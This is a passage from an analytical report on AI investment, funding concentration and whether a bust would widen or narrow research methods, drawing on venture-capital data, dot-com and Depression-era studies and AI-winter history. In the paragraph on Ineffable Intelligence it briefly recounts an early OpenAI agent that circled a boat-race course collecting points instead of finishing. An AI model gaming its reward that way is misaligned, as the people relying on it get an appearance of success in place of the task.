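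Anthropic's flotation suggests that investors had not turned against AI as a whole. On 19 November, with American share indexes at seven-month lows, its shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Extra shares later took the total to $93.5 billion. In a real bust, a company with $895 billion of commitments and an operating loss could not have sold its shares to the public.

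Still, investors were paying less than they had expected to. In October Tully had anticipated a valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, and by early December it was worth $1.4 trillion, about 21 times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. If investors eventually pay 25 times profits and Anthropic earns a 30% profit margin, it needs annual revenue of about $187 billion to justify its current value, or 2.8 times the current rate. It would get there in under nine months at last quarter's growth, but would take more than two and a half years at 10% a quarter.

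OpenAI wants a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, with slower growth and far larger losses. Dina reports that one investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Investors seem to be choosing between AI companies, which is closer to Mathis's soft landing than to a bust.

### Numbers that would settle the argument

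Baker accepts that more people are using AI, but his strongest point is that the growth is overwhelmingly in cheap or free services. Meta's free Muse app had almost 11 million downloads in 40 days, but that popularity does little to repay a data centre unless advertisers pay for it. The best evidence against him is in Anthropic's accounts, which show that about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use. Those customers had contracted to pay $10.8 billion. If that figure rises to a meaningful fraction of what Anthropic owes its suppliers, it will mean businesses have decided they can't do without the product.

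Rents on older chips would test the sceptics' case more directly than any company's profits. If a five-year-old processor still rents for well above its running costs, the lower rows of the break-even table apply and the hyperscalers' accounts are about right. The evidence is mixed. In the summer Anthropic paid far more than the usual price for compute, which suggests a shortage, but in early December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If both reports are right, the shortage may have ended within months.

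AWS's operating margin, which was 39% in the third quarter, is the figure to follow. Depreciation on this year's purchases will build up and put pressure on it in 2027 and 2028. The purchases will have been worth making if AWS grows by 40% a year and keeps its margin near 39%. If sales grow as promised but the margin drops towards 20%, shareholders may be disappointed even though Jassy was right about demand.

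The earliest test will be OpenAI's forecast to investors of $105 billion in revenue in 2027. Its revenue is now running at about $50 billion a year. To meet the forecast by growing at a steady percentage, it would have to reach an annual rate of about $190 billion by next December, nearly four times the current rate.

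## How concentrated AI funding and research are now

The argument that a bust could benefit AI rests on the claim that money and talent are concentrated on scaling language models. Venture capital and computing power have become more concentrated since 2024, but the statistics measure how both are distributed among companies, not among research methods. They therefore don't show whether AI researchers are exploring too few ideas.

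### Venture capital

Investors put $412.7 billion into American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and America's venture capital trade body. That is more than they invested in any full year of the past decade, and 86% of it went to AI companies.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American venture capital | 215 | 319 | 413 |
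| AI companies | 116 | 209 | 356 |
| Everything else | 99 | 110 | 57 |
| Deals under $100 million, AI or not | 94 | 106 | 51 |

Judging by the last two rows, the huge rounds seem to have added to ordinary venture investing rather than taken money from it. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, companies outside AI will get about $114 billion and deals under $100 million will total about $103 billion, both close to last year's figures. Perhaps small deals would have grown without the huge rounds.

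AI's share of the number of deals was 43% in both 2025 and early 2026, while its share of the money rose by 20 points, so the increase came from larger deals. The first-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA (2026) shows that five companies raised $195.6 billion. Together with Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter, that is 63% of all venture capital invested in the first half of the year, although investors had promised $15 billion of that round earlier.

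The 86% covers more than language models. PitchBook's AI category also includes the payments company Stripe, the arms maker Anduril and many start-ups that build products on someone else's model. PitchBook expects a record 10,000-plus American companies to raise their first venture round this year, and says one reason is that founders no longer have to train their own models. Start-ups that use existing models increase the number of organisations in AI without adding many new methods.

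Funding became less concentrated over the summer. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts AI's share of American venture money at 82.7% for the first nine months of the year, which implies about 69% for the third quarter. The worldwide share that quarter was 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, up from 16 in the second quarter, and half of all money went to companies founded since 2022. So money was already reaching more organisations before share prices fell in the autumn, although total funding fell 25% from the previous quarter.

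There are also few people choosing where the money goes. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money that investors committed to American venture funds in the first quarter. A founder with an unusual idea has fewer independent funders to approach than the number of start-ups suggests.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch's *Who owns the world's compute?* The figures are approximate because Epoch can't trace every chip and compares chips by their top speed at one kind of arithmetic.

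Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier labs was using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using the most. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the hardware they use, so a company can reach the frontier with rented compute.

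These labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, either. Epoch AI thinks a lot of it lies outside the top labs, but expects the labs' share to grow quickly. A new lab with money can therefore still rent chips today, but this may get harder in a few years if the frontier labs keep expanding faster than the supply of chips.

### Researchers

AI researchers began moving into industry long before the current boom. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006.

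Some of the best-known researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, are now leaving large companies for new ones. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, and four of the six senior people who joined him as "co-founders" in September also came from DeepMind. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) describes a company started by people who had worked on DeepMind's world models. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thore Graepel, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, launched a London lab of that name in October.

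A few famous departures show that experienced researchers can leave an AI giant during a boom, perhaps more easily than in a bust, because investors are eager to fund them. They don't show where most researchers work. The researchers who leave also take ideas that their old employer already knows well. Silver's new lab, for example, is returning to the approach DeepMind favoured before language models became dominant.

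### What the papers are about

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) is the classic study of whether AI research has narrowed. It sorted AI preprints by topic, based on the words in them, and measured how evenly they were spread over the topics. Diversity had stagnated in the years before 2020, so a good deal of the narrowing came before ChatGPT. Papers with authors from private companies were less varied than academic ones, more influential, and more concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

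A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), compared papers in several fields before and after language models became popular. It treats each paper as a list of key terms with the share of the paper's terminology that each one makes up. If P and Q are the lists for two papers and M is their average, then:

distance = √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how much the terms in two papers differ. It is 0 if the papers use the same terms in equal shares and 1 if they have no terms in common. If P and Q are the shares of terms in each paper and M is the average of the two, the distance is the square root of the average of D(P, M) and D(Q, M). D(P, M) is the sum of p × log2(p/m) over all the terms, where p is a term's share in P and m is its share in M. Suppose one paper divides its terms equally between "language model" and "reinforcement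 learning", and another between "language model" and "logic". Both D terms are then 0.5, so the distance is about 0.71. The average distance over many pairs of papers measures how varied a field is.

Computer science papers became more alike after 2022, while the similarity among physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. The study attributes the change in computer science to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI, as they have on new areas before. Much of the similarity between papers comes from their format, so the study also repeated the measurement with 105 stock phrases removed.

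This supports the claim of crowding only loosely, because the study covers computer science as a whole. If database researchers start to study how language models search databases, computer science becomes less varied even though nobody in AI has given up on a method. Topics are also a poor guide to methods, since two papers about robots may use completely different designs.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues more directly that the dominance of models that predict one word after another narrows the search for better designs. It accepts that researchers have good reasons to converge, because shared tools and benchmarks help everyone work faster. The paper also asserts that progress is faster when researchers explore more solutions. This may be true, but the paper doesn't measure how much convergence has slowed progress.

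### The labs trying something else

No venture capital table breaks down AI funding by method, so the best available evidence is a list of labs that say they are trying a different method.

| Lab | Approach | Raised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience, without human data | 1,100 |
| AMI Labs | World models for planning | 1,030 |
| World Labs | World models of physical space | 1,000 |
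| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | 310 |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | 13.5 |

Yann LeCun left Meta to build AMI Labs. He hopes its world models will eventually help machines plan how to reach abstract goals, such as entering a new market, as well as how to move objects. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in late May supported the design in theory but found that current models remain brittle. AMI raised its money with no plans for revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

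World Labs, founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, works on world models that produce spaces a user can explore, which is harder than making a convincing video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can turn a text description into a realistic scene, but an AI agent can stay in it for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. Transformer reports that World Labs has said such systems, including one of its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

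A world model may not have to be a rival to a language model. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal activity came to represent the board, which it had never been shown. In a later experiment, a model learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. If language models can learn good world models by themselves, the companies in the table add less variety than they seem to.

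Ineffable Intelligence departs further from current methods. Silver wants to produce intelligence through reinforcement learning, instead of using it to improve a model that has already learned from human text. His example is AlphaZero, which started with no examples of chess games and learned to beat the best chess program by playing. This approach is harder to apply outside games like chess because most of life has no clear winner. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles collecting points instead.

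The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026), calls Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round a European record. The round valued the company at $5 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, gives the same figure for September. Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for a long time.

Unreasonable Labs has the least fashionable idea and by far the least money, about one-eightieth of what Ineffable raised. Its co-founder Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks a language model can recombine what it has learned but can't form truly new concepts. He wants to connect a language model to a symbolic system, a structured set of concepts that it can keep changing after training. In an early test, the company's system suggested a butterfly-wing structure for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. But Transformer's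 journalists gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar suggestion.

The frontier labs are looking for new methods too. DeepMind is working on world models and OpenAI on new architectures. Meta has hired the researcher who led DeepMind's world model effort, and Microsoft is developing models that generate video game environments as people play. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is a roughly even chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas. A lab that agrees with him has a strong reason to spend something on finding them.

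### Against a year's spending on language models

The five labs in the table raised about $3.5 billion in total. That is about 1% of what American AI companies raised in the first half of 2026, and less than 0.5% of the $770 billion in capital expenditure that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects for hyperscalers this year.

OpenAI's compute budget is a fairer comparison than the hyperscalers' spending, which includes chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and it used roughly half of its compute for research in 2025. If that proportion still holds, its research compute will cost about $25 billion this year, seven times what the five labs raised. The labs' money also has to cover salaries and last for several years. Spread over three years, it comes to less than $1.25 billion a year, or under 5% of what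 OpenAI would spend on research compute in 2026.

A broader count would triple the total to about $10.4 billion. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, got $5 billion from Nvidia in July, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). Jeff Dean's new lab has $1.2 billion, and Emulate was seeking up to $700 million in September. But Dean hasn't said what his lab will build, and Sutskever's first product is expected to be a language model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The two labs' money, 60% of the larger total, could therefore also go to language models.

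The count also leaves out robotics companies, which raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Some of them may be using methods that have little to do with language models. The largest omission is the frontier labs' own spending on alternatives. If OpenAI used 7% of its compute budget for them, it would spend as much this year as all five labs in the table raised. Outsiders don't know the real figure, so the frontier labs could be the biggest source of variety in AI, even though people accuse them of crowding it out.

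### Open-weight models

Open-weight models also spread AI, because people can run and modify a strong model without paying to train it. Epoch AI estimated in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, a gap in ability it compared to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the leader can manage tasks a little under half as long, which is still good enough for many customers.

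These models add organisations at the frontier, some of them in China, but they are language models too, so they add almost no variety in methods. They help unconventional research mainly indirectly. For instance, a start-up that wants to attach a symbolic system to a language model can download a good one instead of spending its first billion on training.

### Would a bust cut the variety first?

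The new labs may show that the boom is funding a variety of research, which would quickly be cut in a bust. But $3.5 billion may also be too little to count as variety.

The second reading depends on what the money is for. OpenAI's compute budget for 2025 was about $17 billion, a third of this year's $50 billion, and it used a little over a million H100-equivalents on average that year, or roughly $16,000 a year for each. A lab that spent half of a $1 billion round on compute at that price could run about 32,000 of them for a year. OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4. A billion dollars is therefore tiny beside the frontier labs' current budgets. It is enough for a serious first test of an idea, but probably not to find out whether the idea still works at the scale of today's best models.

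World Labs reached that limit without any bust. In September, before the worst of the autumn's selling, the company agreed to join the chip maker AMD, where Li will become chief scientist (World Labs, 2026). It said that going further required "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware". Its research will continue, and in November it showed a version of its Atlas model that people can explore in real time. But one of the three billion-dollar labs in the table will soon stop being independent.

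The boom's largest companies also support smaller ones. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable runs on Google's cloud. Dina (2026) writes in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Safe Superintelligence expects Nvidia's money to give it ten times as much compute within a year, on Nvidia's chips. After the autumn's fall in Nvidia's shares, whoever replaces Jensen Huang as chief executive may be less willing to spend $5 billion on a lab with no product.

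The first reading seems closer to the truth, though a bust might not threaten every lab at once. A lab that raised $1.1 billion in April and spends $250 million a year could go more than four years without raising more, and in a bust it could rent chips more cheaply. The labs at risk are those still raising their first large round and those that will need a second while investors are frightened. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies don't know what products the companies are planning. The companies may be keeping quiet to stop competitors from copying them, but investors are less likely to accept that in a bust.

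## What earlier busts did to venture capital and technical careers

American venture capital fell 81% between 2000 and 2003, from $105.0 billion to $19.7 billion. Most of the decline was in funding for internet companies. Investors had plenty of other technologies to choose from, so if busts send money to neglected ideas, that should have happened then.

### Where venture money went after 2000

The table combines two sets of American government statistics from Science and Engineering Indicators (2008), *U.S. venture capital investment, by industry and Internet-related* and *U.S. venture capital investment, by number of businesses and financing stage*. Its rows overlap because an internet company also belongs to an industry and a financing stage.

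| $ billion | 1998 | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All venture capital | 21.1 | 105.0 | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| Internet-related | 11.4 | 79.4 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Biotechnology | 1.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Semiconductors and electronics | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Industry and energy | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Seed and start-up stage, all industries | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

No industry received more venture capital in 2003 than in 2000. Biotechnology funding fell least, by 14%, and its share of the total rose from 4% to 19% because funding for everything else fell faster. Investors mostly stopped investing, although the shares alone would suggest that they moved from the internet to biotechnology.

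Later funding looks low when compared with the peak of a bubble, though. Between 1998 and 2006, funding for biotechnology and semiconductors roughly tripled, while internet funding fell by 14%. That looks more like redirection, but it was slow and might have happened without a crash, since biotechnology funding had already grown fivefold in the eight years before 1998.

Energy is the best example of a neglected field that revived. Venture investment in alternative energy rose 190% in 2006, to $537.6 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. Venture Capital Investing in 2006 Posts a Five-Year High*. PNNL, an American government laboratory, links the renewed interest in energy to the rise in oil prices that began in 2003–2004. Investors moved into energy when customers had a new reason to buy, several years after the internet companies collapsed. They were also returning to the web in 2006,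 when information services had their busiest year since 2000.

The youngest companies lost the most funding. Seed and start-up money, which pays for research and for proving that an idea works, fell by 90% between 2000 and 2002, while later-stage money, which includes some buyouts, fell by 68%. By 2006 total venture investment was 23% above its 1998 level, but seed and start-up money was still 35% below. Seed money fell even in biotechnology. Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. venture capital seed disbursements, by industry category* (2006), which uses a narrower definition of seed money, gives $40.6 million for biotechnology in 2000 and $15.3 million in 2004, so nearly all of the industry's funding went to companies past that stage.

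The crash also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the internet. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied companies outside information technology whose investors also owned internet companies. Their chances of raising more money fell significantly more than those of similar companies with other investors. Poor company quality doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when several venture firms had backed the same company, those with more internet investments were less likely to keep funding it.

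This suggests that a bust could also hurt unfashionable AI research, because a lab pursuing a completely different method can lose its funding if its backer loses a fortune on language models. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, depends partly on Nvidia's money.

### Why investors left instead of switching

In the late 1990s, many venture capitalists believed that an internet company had to "Get Big Fast", spending heavily to win customers before anyone else did. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) ask why these investors didn't back smaller and cheaper companies when this strategy failed.

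In the model that Goldfarb and his colleagues propose, venture capitalists learn this lesson, but their outside investors see only that start-ups are failing, not which strategy each one followed. The investors also know that venture capitalists have a reason to keep gambling, because they share in the profits but not the losses. After enough failures the investors withdraw, just as the venture capitalists are starting to choose better projects, and the result is "a crash rather than a correction".

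New commitments to internet venture funds fell by a factor of 53, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. In the model, the money returns once the better projects succeed. By late 2004 there were only early signs of this, with ten venture-backed internet companies going public in one quarter.

Goldfarb and colleagues admit that the large institutions behind venture funds are probably too sophisticated to be this ignorant, so the story fits ordinary stock market investors better. It could easily fit AI too, since an investor who can't distinguish a world model from a language model may sell stakes in both kinds of company. A large company that funds its own research is less prone to this, because its managers know which projects failed and can move the budget to others.

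Even well-informed institutions may have to cut back on venture capital when their other assets lose value. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) explains that a pension fund usually wants a fixed share of its assets in venture capital, say 15%. Suppose a fund has $100 billion, with $15 billion of it in venture capital, and its other assets fall by 20%. Venture capital is now 18% of the remaining $83 billion, because nobody has yet marked down the start-ups. To get back to 15%, the pension fund must hold about $2.5 billion less in venture capital, so it commits less to new venture funds, whatever they plan to invest in.

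### Experiments lose funding first

The largest study of whether investors back bolder ideas when money is scarce suggests that they do the opposite, which makes it less likely that a smaller amount of money would do more good. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. It compared start-ups funded in quarters when investors were backing many new companies with those funded in quieter quarters.

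| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed by the end of 2010 | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public ($ million) | 376 | 200 |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that went public. Companies funded in active quarters failed more often, but those that went public were worth nearly twice as much and produced more influential inventions. Multiplying the chance of going public by the average value gives $38 million for each start-up funded in an active quarter and $26 million for each one funded in a quiet quarter. So investors in active quarters weren't just backing worse companies.

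These averages could reflect the inflated share prices of the late 1990s. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in the same year, adjusting for industry and revenue. They estimate that doubling the number of start-ups funded in a quarter raises the failure rate by 9.5 percentage points and the value of a company that goes public by 16%. Without the start-ups funded in 1998–2000, the effect on failure drops to 4 points, but the effect on value is about the same, at 17%, so the dot-com years don't explain the higher values.

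Exciting inventions may instead attract money, rather than money making investors bolder. To separate the two explanations, the study used how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds often treat buyouts and venture capital as one category, so money tends to flow into both together. When venture capital grew for this reason, investors still backed riskier and more inventive start-ups, and the effect was even stronger.

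The likely explanation is what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk, the danger that a promising company won't be able to raise its next round. Suppose one start-up needs one more round before it can support itself and another needs three. If each round has a 90% chance of coming through, their chances of raising all the money they need are 90% and 73%. If the chance per round falls to 60%, those chances fall to 60% and 22%. That is a drop of a third for the first start-up and 70% for the second, even though neither idea has got any worse.

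An investor could avoid the problem by providing all the money at the start, but then could not stop funding if early results were bad. The new AI labs that raised a billion dollars in one round have this kind of protection.

Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of recessions in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation*, using 2.68 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2017. The number of early-stage venture deals falls by about 30% in a recession, while late-stage deals hardly change. The chance that a patent from an early-stage venture-backed company ranks in the most-cited 1% also falls, from about 3% to about 2%, and these companies' patents draw on a narrower range of fields and cite less academic science.

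Individual companies' patents don't get worse in recessions, so the decline in quality seems to come from investors choosing different companies. Start-ups that raised money in the six months before a recession didn't show the same decline. Investors also give a larger share of their money to companies they've already invested in. In a survey that Howell and colleagues cite, 44% of venture capitalists who slowed their investing during the COVID-19 pandemic said their main reason was either to save cash or to concentrate on companies closer to profit.

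Recessions didn't move much money between industries either. Six of the eight industries that Howell and colleagues examined kept about the same share of deals. But these recessions affected the whole economy, and a bust confined to AI could leave other industries better able to attract investors. The dot-com crash is a closer match, and biotechnology kept most of its venture funding through it.

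Two findings support the hopeful view. In *Short-Term America Revisited*, Gompers and Lerner argue that booms can overfund sectors so badly that venture capital becomes much less effective there, so some of the investment lost in a bust wouldn't be missed. Research reviewed by Janeway and colleagues also found that booms don't always bring variety. Since 2014, industries that received more money for very large late-stage rounds have seen bigger falls in the number of start-ups getting early funding. The proposed reason is that a few late-stage investors pick a few companies to make huge, and early investors then back the companies they think will be picked.

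The AI boom resembles that pattern, since a handful of companies received most of the money. A bust that ended the huge rounds might reduce the pressure to back favourites. But the number of American companies raising their first venture round is heading for a record this year, which makes it harder to argue that large rounds are crowding out small ones.

### Inventors in the Great Depression

Not all inventors depend on venture capitalists. In the 1930s the largest group of American inventors worked independently. *Crisis Innovation*, by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, compares how patenting changed during the Great Depression in places with more and less financial distress. Patenting had followed similar trends in both before the Depression, but then independent inventors in the more distressed places suddenly produced fewer patents, and the drop lasted.

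Patenting fell in every major field of technology, so inventors weren't abandoning one crowded field for another. But according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Crisis Innovation* (2020), the average quality of the remaining patents rose enough to make up for the smaller number. Later patents cited the group as a whole about as often as they would have without the distress.

Independent inventors and venture capitalists had different reasons to cut back, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the one that recessions make venture-backed patents less influential. An inventor short of money will probably drop the least promising ideas, while a venture capitalist will drop the ones that need the most money later, which can include the best. Academics with unusual ideas about AI may resemble the independent inventors if they can work with little computing power, but a start-up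 that has to train large models depends on venture capitalists.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of what people hope a bust will produce. A field can keep producing well-cited work while everyone in it follows the same approach, and an invention that opens a new approach may take decades to get noticed.

### The companies that grew through the crash

Google and Amazon, often cited by people who think busts are good for new ideas, both raised money before the dot-com crash and grew into giants after it. Amazon went public in 1997, and the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested in Google in early 1999, a year before share prices peaked. Google was a risky bet then because Yahoo and AltaVista already offered search, and a partner at a rival firm, Bessemer, wouldn't meet the founders. Sequoia's $12.5 million stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. Google is better evidence that investors take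 chances in a boom than that they take them in a bust.

Others point out that many of America's 500 largest companies began in recessions. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf see no conflict with their results, because start-ups from quiet quarters were more likely to go public. But lists of companies that began in recessions have survivorship bias, because they include only those that lasted long enough for people to remember them. They leave out companies that began in the same recessions and failed, successful companies that began in booms, and companies that never began because nobody would fund them.

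In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, an average quiet quarter produced about 12 companies that later went public, while an average active quarter produced about 21, worth nearly twice as much each. The companies from quiet quarters would look impressive on their own, but a reader who saw only those could not tell what was lost because investors put in less money.

People remember the most famous failures as well as the survivors, which can mislead pessimists too. Goldfarb and colleagues avoided both problems by starting with business plans that one venture fund had received, most of which it didn't back. Of 788 internet companies that launched a product, 48% were still offering it in 2004, independently or under a new owner. About 14% of the companies closed each year, a rate similar to that of American carmakers in the early 1900s. Companies with private investors were no more likely to survive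 than the rest.

So a bust doesn't have to wipe out small companies that can operate cheaply, and it may even create some. Howell and colleagues cite work by Babina, which found that employees of struggling companies leave to start their own. But the biggest fall in the cost of starting a software company came in 2006, when venture funding was recovering. New cloud computing services let founders rent small amounts of computing power instead of buying servers. Janeway and colleagues credit this change with many new start-ups and a large rise in early-stage investment.

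Open-weight models and cheap second-hand chips could lower costs in a similar way for AI founders who build on existing models.

### Where technical workers went

A neglected approach needs people as well as money. Schaffer (2021), writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, sets out two opposite predictions about workers in a downturn. Start-ups might find it easier to hire, because people who lose a job at a large company give up less by joining one. Or workers might avoid start-ups because they want more security.

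Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024), in *Flight to Safety*, found that job seekers turned from less-established start-ups to more-established ones during the COVID-19 downturn. They used records of which companies people searched for and applied to on AngelList Talent, a website where start-ups recruit. The same individuals changed their behaviour, so the result can't just reflect a different mix of people looking for work.

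New job seekers didn't make up for the loss. The less-established companies received fewer applications relative to the others and hired less. NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Labor Supply to Startups* reports that experienced, high-quality applicants were especially likely to stay away. A lab with an unusual idea could therefore lose its best candidates and its investors at the same time. The pandemic combined a sudden health crisis with an unusual amount of government help, so people might behave differently in a long technology slump.

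The dot-com crash is better evidence of long-term effects. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French employment records to follow skilled workers who took their first job during the boom. VoxEU's *Beware of tech bubbles* reports that the share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology almost doubled, to 30%, then fell back close to its old level when the boom ended around 2002. So people choosing their first job responded quickly to the crash.

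People who were already in the industry lost out more slowly. They began on wages 5% higher than similar workers who had started elsewhere, but fifteen years later they earned 6% less. If the gap changed at a steady rate, they fell behind after about seven years, and over the whole fifteen years they earned only about a month's pay less in total.

Hombert and Matray (2021) found that the gap was concentrated in scientific and technical jobs, which fits the idea that skills go out of date faster when a technology is changing quickly. A person who learned the tools of 1999 had to compete a few years later with people who had learned newer ones. Hombert and Matray also found that the gap wasn't explained by job losses, weak demand for technology services, or the boom attracting less able workers.

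American students also reacted to the crash. The Computing Research Association's annual survey found that the number of new computer science majors at universities that award doctorates in the subject roughly halved between 2000 and 2006. Students avoided the whole subject, including parts of it that were short of people, and not just the kind of computing that had produced failed shopping websites. An AI bust could also drive away students who would otherwise have worked on neglected methods, and the loss would show up years later, when they would have been finishing their doctorates.

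### Could AI researchers afford to be bolder?

Leading AI researchers differ from most of the workers in these studies. There are few of them, and many have earned enough to live without a salary for years, so they should care less about finding a safe employer. A bust could also reduce the pay they would give up by leaving a lab. Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab earns $1 million in salary and $4 million in shares each year, and a start-up offers $500,000. Moving would mean giving up $4.5 million a year, or $2.1 million if the lab's shares had fallen by 60%.

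The lab could respond by granting more shares, and the start-up's own shares would probably be worth less too. The bigger obstacle is that a researcher's savings can pay for living expenses but rarely for a large training run. Someone whose idea needs only a few chips could use a bust to work on it, but someone who needs thousands would still have to convince an employer or investors, when investors prefer companies close to making a profit.

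Their skills could also become outdated quickly. The French study covers ordinary skilled workers near the start of their careers, so its 6% figure shouldn't be used to estimate a famous researcher's pay. Outdated skills probably reduce pay more widely, though, since frontier engineers' most valuable knowledge is about one kind of model. The study is evidence that people earn less when their skills age, but not that they move to more original work.

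Most of them also work for companies that don't rely on venture capital, so the research on start-ups is little help in predicting their next project. A more relevant and more encouraging study by Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming, described by Howell and colleagues, found that listed companies' inventions shifted in recessions from work that brings quick profits to exploratory work that pays off later. One explanation is that a company gives up less by experimenting when its usual products aren't selling well.

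Most research finds that companies invent less overall in recessions, so exploratory work can take a larger share of a smaller total. The usual explanation for the shift toward exploratory work also may not apply to a frontier lab. If customers kept buying its language models through a bust but investors stopped covering its losses, the lab would have a strong reason to concentrate on those models.

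## What AI's own funding collapses did to rival methods

AI researchers have lost funding before, in periods they call AI winters. These resemble an AI bust more closely than the dot-com crash does, because AI already had rival methods and we can see which of them gained.

Two methods of AI competed from the 1950s onwards. Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and a computer applies them using logic. Symbolic AI dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, while neural networks were neglected.

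### How neural networks lost out

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine called the Mark I Perceptron with money from the US military. The historian Thomas Haigh describes it in *Between the Booms*, an article in Communications of the ACM. A crude 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Training strengthened or weakened the weights until the machine sorted its sample images correctly.

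A single layer of weights can't learn some very simple tasks. Take a unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. The unit fires if:

w1 x1 + w2 x2 > θ

Here w1 and w2 are the weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose the unit should fire when exactly one input is on. Then w1 and w2 must each be greater than θ, and θ can't be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off. But then w1 + w2 is greater than θ too, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train one.

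Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and many people blame the book for the decline of neural networks. Minsky himself said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". The dates don't really fit, though. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drew on interviews with many of the people involved. Two of the three main groups had given up years before the book came out:

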